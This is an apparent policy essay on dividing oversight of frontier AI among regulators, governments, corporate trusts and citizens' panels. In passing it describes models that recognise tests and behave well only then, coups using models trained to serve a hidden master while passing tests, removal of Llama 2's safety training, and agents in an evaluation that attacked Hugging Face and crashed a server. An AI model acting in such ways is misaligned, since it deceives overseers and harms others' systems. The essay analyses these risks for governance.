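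The three reviewers could easily make the same mistakes when assessing frontier AI. They may all read the same safety report from the developer, run the same public tests and recruit from the same small group of specialists. If a model recognises a standard test and behaves well during it, all three could reach the same wrong conclusion. A fourth reviewer with the same documents would add little. It would be more useful to get one of the existing three its own access to the developer's logs.

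### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation already has many regulators, each with the legal power to ground aircraft in its own territory. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that having many regulators can help little when they rely on one another's work.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. It had delegated much of the checking to a unit of Boeing employees who assessed compliance on the FAA's behalf. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, that unit was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. Delegation was sensible in that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, but they worked for a company that wanted it approved quickly.

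The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Key FAA officials did not know how much stronger the system had become, and the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

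Regulators abroad did not repeat this work. Under agreements between countries, they generally accept the certificate of the manufacturer's home regulator and examine only selected features themselves. This saves a lot of duplicated work. But dozens of approvals therefore depended on the FAA's findings, many of which depended on Boeing's, so $c$ was close to 1 for the danger in MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the type of failure involved and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

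Regulators then acted in this order:

- **11 March.** China grounded the MAX first, pointing to similarities between the two crashes. Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.
- **12 March.** Singapore, Australia and Britain suspended flights, and the EU's aviation agency then did so across the bloc. India announced a ban that night. The FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft.
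- **13 March.** Canada acted after satellite data suggested that the two planes had followed similar paths. The United States grounded the MAX a few hours later.

The regulator with the most information about the aircraft was thus among the last to ground it. The FAA said it was waiting for data, which is defensible, but it had also certified the plane and had its own decision to defend. China had less evidence, and its motives may have been mixed because it was in a trade dispute with the United States. But China and every other country could act without American permission.

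Foreign regulators relied less on the FAA when the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020, while Canada and the EU did their own reviews, added conditions and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX only in January 2023. Congress also tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf.

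Governments that plan to recognise one another's AI tests should expect the same weakness. Mutual recognition is reasonable for routine checks if each government keeps the power to suspend a model and at least one other tester examines the most dangerous capabilities using evidence it gathered itself.

### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, the dispute over which level of government should regulate AI has mostly been about preemption, where national law displaces state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary framework instead. Fortune (2025) reported that 741 state AI bills were then pending. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which the National Law Review later highlighted, that preemption would require an act of Congress.

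In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI by putting a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. They offered to cut it to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The White House then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

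The industry's case rests largely on the cost of complying with many different laws. CCIA, a technology trade association, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and about 561 billion dollars of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, and bills that fail impose no compliance costs.

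Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* contains a better argument, which is that California's laws could in effect set AI policy for the whole country because the leading companies are there. This is a real democratic problem because Texans can't vote for California's legislators, and the small model above left out this kind of spillover. How serious the problem is depends on the law. A California rule about how companies train their models could change the product that Texans use, but SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents, which Texans can also read.

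#### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how models are used. In exchange, it offered federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling.

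Roll Call noted that the authority of CAISI, the federal testing centre that was to run the new system, would also end three years after enactment. Unless Congress renewed CAISI's authority, states would have regained their powers just as the federal replacement ended.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the federal half of the bargain the best proposal so far but opposed the bargain as a whole. He argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that only the federal government can write and update detailed technical rules for the AI industry. For example, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and he sees no realistic way for the state to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality standard for these frameworks.

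Bullock objected to how much state law the draft would override. Courts interpreting other preemption clauses have considered what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by changing how they train models. Bullock was even more concerned about laws that states had not yet written, since the risks of AI may be very different by 2029. He proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal rule overrides only the state rules it replaces.

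#### Reverse federalism

OpenAI had meanwhile found another way to get uniform rules, which Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls "reverse federalism". States pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the model. He wants states to limit themselves to safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave national-security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

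The expertise argument for federal authority is sound for testing. But it does not justify stopping states from demanding documents or suing over broken promises, since that work requires legal expertise more than biological expertise. The argument also relies on what the federal government could do, rather than what its small testing centre can do now.

Reverse federalism also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because companies can get much of the uniformity they want without preemption if three large states can align their laws voluntarily. However, OpenAI strongly influences what the states copy. Gizmodo, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a state-by-state lobbying campaign for favourable rules.

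Copying a law can also spread its flaws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the three states' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, unlike the June draft's. The attack on Hugging Face exposed that gap in California's law, and near-identical laws elsewhere are likely to have it too. Three states that share a definition therefore provide little more independent review than one. Forkast reported that after the attack OpenAI presented its support for stronger Californian requirements as part of the same strategy, so other states may copy a correction too.

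#### From the July bill to December

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would expressly protect state laws on the use of AI and on minors. The bill had federal rules in all three areas, which made it close to Bullock's one-to-one approach. But the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, which seems inconsistent with the word "new", and it mentions no expiry date like the one in June.

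Preemption was still under consideration in the Senate in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive.

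| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models and systems | Ten years, then five |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date in the summary |
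| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal act | Not applicable to stronger laws |

By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would displace stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and any bill still needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Passing one may well require some preemption of state laws.

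A federal floor is the best of these arrangements for catastrophic risk. It deals with the spillovers, lets Congress use federal expertise, and leaves a state free to act if the federal agency is weak or captured. As industry will point out, a floor still allows fifty different sets of extra duties. Congress could reduce that burden by standardising the forms and deadlines for reports while letting states ask for more information. If passing a law requires a further concession, one-to-one preemption with an expiry date is much safer than a ban on regulating "development".

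### How the EU splits enforcement

The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, but its enforcement is divided. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the AI systems that people build with them, such as tools for hiring or medical triage. This division roughly follows where harm could occur and who has the expertise to prevent it. A handful of models are used across the EU and few people can assess them, while a national regulator is more likely to know how local hospitals work.

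Suppose a French company builds a triage tool on another developer's model. A French authority oversees the tool, and the EU's AI Office oversees the model. If the French investigators need information about the model and can't get it, they can ask the AI Office to obtain it. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise both.

The Act also sets out a procedure for handling disagreements, which American states lack. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can restrict it at once on its own territory, but must tell the Commission and the other countries. They normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate action too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. One regulator can therefore act first,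 as China did with the MAX, without leaving each of the other countries to work out its own response.

This division has weaknesses at both the national and EU levels. National authorities vary widely in funding and expertise, and several governments were late in appointing them. Only the Commission can enforce the rules against model developers, so if political pressure makes the AI Office cautious, no national authority can fine a developer in its place.

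The EU accepted that risk because of its experience with data-protection law, under which the country where a company has its main European base usually leads the investigation. Many large technology companies chose Ireland, and critics have for years accused its regulator of being slow and lenient. A single enforcer for AI models removes the incentive to choose a country for its lenient regulator. A useful safeguard would be to require the Commission to explain publicly, by a deadline, any refusal to act on a national authority's request.

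### One international body or many

No world government can impose minimum standards on nations, so international rules depend on the consent of the countries they bind. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine whether one central AI body would work better than several separate ones. The paper defines centralisation as the degree to which a set of AI issues falls under a single umbrella organisation.

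One argument for a central body is political power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, even though climate negotiators were trying to reduce these powerful greenhouse gases.

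Cost also favours centralisation. Each separate organisation needs its own secretariat and machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Each extra meeting is harder for poor countries and charities to attend, whereas companies can afford to send people to all of them.

However, central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The Uruguay Round, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. This comparison overstates how much the number of parties slowed the talks, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But AI has two features that the paper associates with slow negotiations: a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know far more than governments.

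Central bodies can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one organisation, and an outdated mandate affects everything it covers. A failed flagship institution could discredit better proposals that come later. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that scattered bodies are also vulnerable to capture, since only powerful players can lobby all of them at once.

Strict international rules drive countries away, so the rules that every country accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations partly so that an American president could join without Senate approval. Any AI treaty that needed both the United States and China would face the same problem.

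Cihon and colleagues find that policy coordination could improve under either centralised or fragmented governance. Trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO without a central planner, but this took decades, a long time given how fast AI is developing. They conclude that design details matter more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching the existing bodies before deciding whether to centralise.

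The UN has since opted for broad participation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The panel summarises evidence every year but can't prescribe policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Although neither body can inspect developers or issue orders, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

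Lehane describes Sam Altman's proposal for an American-led forum that would accept narrower membership in exchange for closer cooperation. The forum would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them. Access to frontier models would be a strong incentive to comply. But the forum would depend on the government that hosts the leading companies, and it might leave out China. The June draft of the Great American AI Act took a similar approach to technical standards. It excluded China from the planned coalitions unless the US Trade Representative certified that China complied with WTO rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

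Sharing evidence is the easiest of these functions to centralise, because a country gives up little control by reading a report. For countries without their own testers, the UN panel could be the only source of evidence that no developer or rival government controls. If all governments rely on one annual summary, they will share its mistakes, so the panel should publish its disagreements and the data behind its conclusions. A global body with power to license models looks much less promising for now, since the countries with the most advanced models would have to agree to obey it.

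### Signs that the division is failing

Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, and whether the bodies act to complement each other and fill gaps. They propose doing this with surveys of officials, maps of the links between organisations, and software to search official texts for contradictions.

**Forum shopping** means choosing whichever authority is most likely to give the desired answer. Companies do it by relocating, or by taking part only where the rules are voluntary. Governments do it too. Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, the G7 rejected it after American opposition, and the talks moved to the OECD. Powerful countries usually win at this, as when they moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to another UN agency and then to the WTO. Forum shopping occasionally helps the public, as when campaigners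 against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and got a ban through a separate treaty. It is worrying when it repeatedly moves decisions to bodies with weaker powers.

Officials can easily find duplicated work by counting how often a developer has to send the same facts to different authorities in different formats. They should cut repeated copies of the same incident report, which add nothing, but be careful about cutting repeated tests. Three tests that use separate evidence reduce the miss rate from 20 percent to under 1 percent. Budget-cutters will be more tempted to cut the tests than the reports because the tests cost more.

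Gaps in authority are the hardest to notice because no official is responsible for looking for them. One practical way to find them is to work out, for each serious incident, which authority had a duty to act, when it learned of the problem and what it could have done. For both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, this method suggests that reporting duties are weak when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers without causing a catastrophe.

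## Spreading control over the most capable AI systems

Even if every country and every American state regulated frontier models, only a handful of people might be able to direct or stop one. Spreading that control reduces the risk that one company or government could become too powerful to resist because nobody else can match its capabilities. It also increases the risk of misuse, because if everyone has those capabilities, the harm depends on how the most reckless or malicious user acts.

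### How a small group could take power

In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. People who seize power need soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they describe three ways to misuse them:

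- The head of a government, army or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person. An automated brigade could then carry out an order that soldiers would have refused.
- Somebody at a developer trains a model to serve a hidden master while behaving normally in tests. Ministries and armed forces later install it.
- A few senior people keep the strongest systems to themselves and use the advantage to gather power until they can stage a coup.

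Davidson and colleagues think that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Power could also shift without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that a government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automating their work weakens that restraint, and better surveillance could let a state break up protests before they put any pressure on it. Officials might bring this about through a series of purchases that each made policing a little cheaper.

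These are arguments about how a seizure of power could work, and nobody has yet attempted one of this kind. Building an army of obedient machines would take years of visible spending, so a legislature could notice and refuse to fund it. Exclusive access is the more pressing worry because it needs no public decision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model before its release. A law whose duties begin at release would not cover this. A temporary lead could also become permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leader could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour.

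### The case for open weights, and its limits

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Supporters see this as the most direct check on concentration of control. The developer can no longer cut off a customer or quietly change how the downloaded model behaves. Outsiders can search the weights for hidden loyalties, though the methods for this are still unreliable. Above all, someone trying to seize power has much less of an advantage if opponents have comparable systems.

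Open weights only partly equalise power, because running a model takes computing resources. A person with one good computer may be able to run one copy, while a company with a large data centre can run an enormous number and set them all to work on the same plan. Open-weight models have also usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, and exclusive access is dangerous because it gives its holders such a lead.

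Opponents of publishing model weights argue that publication can't be undone and that other people can then remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and three colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars, while keeping its general abilities. Once a model is on other people's computers, its developer can't see how they use it or suspend those who misuse it.

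In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the evidence and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. That advice was reasonable for the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models. The agency also wanted the government to be ready to act if the risks grew.

Whether developers should release a capable model widely depends a lot on how fast defenders can respond to misuse. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so a model that finds flaws may do more good than harm in everyone's hands, provided that defenders get it first. Developing a vaccine takes months at best, and manufacturing and distributing it takes more time. Developers should therefore not publish a model that would substantially help someone make a pandemic virus, even if publishing it would spread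 power in other ways.

### The unilateralist's curse

Giving more actors a dangerous capability creates a problem even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member judges whether the action would do good, and it happens if even one of them decides in favour, so the outcome depends on the judgement of the most optimistic member.

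Suppose that an action, such as publishing a dangerous model, would in fact be harmful, and that each of $n$ holders wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability $p$. The chance that at least one acts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p = 0.1$, the chance that at least one holder acts is 10 percent with one holder, 41 percent with five, and 88 percent with twenty.

The formula assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently, that all are equally likely to err, and that nobody can stop or reverse the action. Shared mistakes weaken the result. If all twenty holders reach the same verdict half the time, because they rely on the same evidence, the chance that somebody acts falls from 88 percent to about 49 percent. (They have the opposite effect on reviewers who can each block a release.)

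Holders can also correct for the problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, so bidders who know this bid less. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a similar point about agents who allow for their own fallibility. But the correction has to be large. For twenty holders to be no more dangerous together than one holder with a 10 percent error rate, each would have to err only about 0.5 percent of the time. Each holder would also need to know how many others have considered the same action and decided against it, which competing companies tend to keep secret.

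*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the unilateralist's curse to discourage action. The objection has some force, because the same arithmetic applies to good actions. If twenty employees know about a hidden danger and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. Unlike most mistakes by a lone whistleblower, though, a mistaken release of model weights cannot be corrected.

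Bostrom and colleagues' analysis of the unilateralist's curse assumes that every agent is altruistic, and malicious agents make the risk much worse. If a million people can download a model and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass murder, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent.

However, the formula is a poor guide to seizures of power, because other people can resist them. Adding holders adds potential plotters, but also rivals with the means to stop them. It is therefore safer for several parties to hold a capability that could help someone take over a state, and for very few to hold one that could help someone start a pandemic. Since the same model may have both capabilities, a designer should aim for a small number of independent holders, each under outside checks.

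### Tools for limiting both dangers

Competition between developers lets customers switch and gives governments some protection against hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one compromised model can't control all of them. The providers need to be independent in practice, because two companies that rent the same data centres or train on each other's outputs may fail together. But competition also rewards whoever releases first, which makes the optimistic errors behind the curse more likely.

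Staged access lets a developer widen use gradually and stop if problems appear. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a small version in February, looked for misuse, and published the full model in November. Today's developers can go more slowly by keeping the weights and giving vetted users revocable online access. However, a long first stage prolongs insiders' exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and it would make sense to include some who have reason to distrust the developer, such as a legislature's auditors and independent security researchers.

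Governments can also pay for computing power and lend it to people outside the large companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, less than 3 percent of the around 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster that year. Isambard-AI is powerful enough for academics to study and test open-weight models, but far too small to train a rival to the best models. A government that decides who may use the machine also gains some power over research, so an independent panel should allocate time on it.

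A consequential use of AI can require approval from several people. American missile crews have long had a similar rule, under which two officers must act together to launch. This protects against a rogue officer, but the president can still order a nuclear strike alone. An AI company could require two approvals to copy a model's weights, switch off its monitors or run it without safeguards, and could configure its computers to block these actions without both. If each of the twenty holders in the earlier example needed two independent approvals, each with a 10 percent error rate, the chance of a harmful action would fall from 88 percent to 18 percent. The second approval adds little if the chief executive can dismiss both approvers, so some companies have created bodies that the chief executive does not control.

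### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can generally remove a majority of its directors. That majority is four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the share follows the public shareholders' vote if most founders can't agree, and it lapses once the group holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

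*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By October they had lost that majority, because one of the Trust's four seats was empty and its appointees held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter at the time, notes that the chief executive broke ties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise, would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote.

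Even if the Trust fills all four of its seats, its control of them is not entirely secure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice of director for one designated seat of the four, or the Trust's removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If employees backed the committee, the Trust would freely control only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz (2026) is probably referring to this process when he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

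It is unclear who holds the trustees accountable. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and loops points out that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check who could remove a trustee or dissolve the Trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who own no shares can still hope for a job at the company, and a two-year ban on working there after leaving the Trust would address this. The ban wouldn't make trustees much harder to find, since far more people could serve as trustees than can test a frontier model.

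The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or opposing Anthropic's management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board over whether to release a dangerous model. The Trust could therefore replace directors after a bad release, but it could not stop the release.

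### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has stronger powers on paper than Anthropic's Trust. It owns only about 26 percent of OpenAI's business, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. These powers are part of an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who also receive notice of major changes. The Foundation is therefore accountable to outside officials with legal powers, while Anthropic's Trust appears not to be.

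The committee has used its authority at least a little. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. Its power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models were still unreleased. The committee also has the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. That right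 might have covered the evaluations, but OpenAI has not published the wording. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to help it monitor the company.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. For a long time Kolter was the only exception. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with experience at the federal AI testing centre, to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment met a condition that the attorneys general had set for late October. But the two directors the Foundation announced in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

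In November 2023, before the Foundation took its present form, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive. It fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had caused the dismissal. The board clearly had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not use it without wrecking the company.

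Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken the kind of check that staff provide when they can walk out. Once AI does most of a developer's work, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive with less fear that staff would leave. A chief executive who wanted to defy the board would also need fewer people's help.

### What ICANN's community can do

The 2016 reform of ICANN, the domain-name body, gave outside groups some of the power that Anthropic and OpenAI leave to boards that choose their own members. ICANN had performed key naming functions under a contract with the US government. In March 2014 the NTIA, the US agency overseeing ICANN, said it would hand its oversight role to a global community. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

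The long gap gave the community time to negotiate replacements for American oversight. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2016), a proposal from the working group that designed these replacements, lists the powers to reject budgets and strategic plans, block changes to the bylaws, remove a director, recall the whole board, and take ICANN to court-enforceable arbitration. ICANN wrote powers of this kind into its bylaws before the contract ended, and a body called the Empowered Community now exercises them. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains that this body formally appoints every director except the president, although the groups entitled to particular seats choose who fills them.

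The five groups that vote in the Empowered Community represent generic domains such as .com, country domains, the registries of internet addresses, ordinary users, and governments. According to Domain Incite, a decision needs at least three votes in favour and no more than one against, so two groups can block it but one alone can't.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation | ICANN's Empowered Community |
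|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Existing directors | Five separate groups |
| Directors they can remove | Four of seven, one subject to an employee vote | All | All except the president |
| Direct power over decisions | None | Can require safety measures and halt releases | Can reject budgets and bylaw changes |
| Outside enforcement | Unclear, since the trust agreement is secret | Two attorneys general | Binding arbitration and courts |
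| Use so far | Appointments | Two formal delays | Apparently no removals of directors |

The community's strongest powers are also largely untested, and the pressure in ICANN's best-known recent controversy came partly from outside the community. In 2020 a private equity firm tried to buy the organisation that runs the .org domain, which many charities use. ICANN's board refused its consent about two weeks after California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged it to. The community's powers may still have influenced the board, since directors know that the community can remove them.

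ICANN's arrangement would need changes to work at an AI company. Its five groups already existed and knew a lot about domain names, whereas the people affected by frontier models have no comparable organisations. The domain industry also has a large say in ICANN, and cloud providers and big customers could gain similar influence over an AI developer. Rejecting a budget takes months, which is too slow to stop a model that is attacking another company's servers.

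The voting rule could still help with the choice of trustees. Anthropic could let five outside organisations remove a trustee by a vote of at least three to one. These could be, for instance, a consumer group, a scientific academy, a trade union, a civil-liberties group and a security research body. They would not need access to secrets or the expertise to judge a model. The trustees would then answer to somebody other than themselves and the company. However, the founders would have to agree to give up influence that no law currently requires them to share.

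## Giving the public a role in decisions

People affected by frontier models have no organisations like the five groups that oversee ICANN, so anyone who wants their judgement has to bring them together. Many Americans would like more say. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to make time for safeguards. But a poll mostly records what people think before they have heard the arguments, and nobody has to act on it. A government or company that wants more than a poll has to choose a question, then the participants, then the evidence they hear, and finally decide how far to commit itself to their answer.

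### Choosing the question

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a public decision is strongest when the decision affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify a public process. By this test, a chatbot's tone is a poor subject, because users can change the settings or switch to another product. Good subjects include the safety threshold a developer must meet before releasing a more capable model, and a major change to the behaviour of a model that many people depend on emotionally.

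Even on a suitable subject, a public panel can't answer every question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

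Suppose a new AI model might help someone make a pathogen. Specialists should estimate how much easier the model makes this. But biologists have no special authority on whether faster drug discovery is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, which is a question of values. The two questions are easily confused, because a specialist who finds a risk acceptable may call it "negligible". The organiser of a public panel can reduce this problem by asking specialists for probabilities and letting the panel decide whether the risk is acceptable.

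### Choosing the people and the evidence

Most organisers of citizens' panels use some form of sortition, a lottery adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Panels on AI vary widely in size. An Irish jury on AI in healthcare had 24 members, who met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A Swiss assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) had 40 members and made 20 proposals. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* involved 503 people in India and the United States.

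Size matters most when the panel votes. If 60 percent of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 24 will still fail to produce a majority for it about 21 percent of the time. For a random sample of 503, the chance is a few in a million. Small panels can also miss whole groups. The probability that a panel of $n$ people includes nobody from a group with population share $s$ is

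$$(1-s)^n,$$

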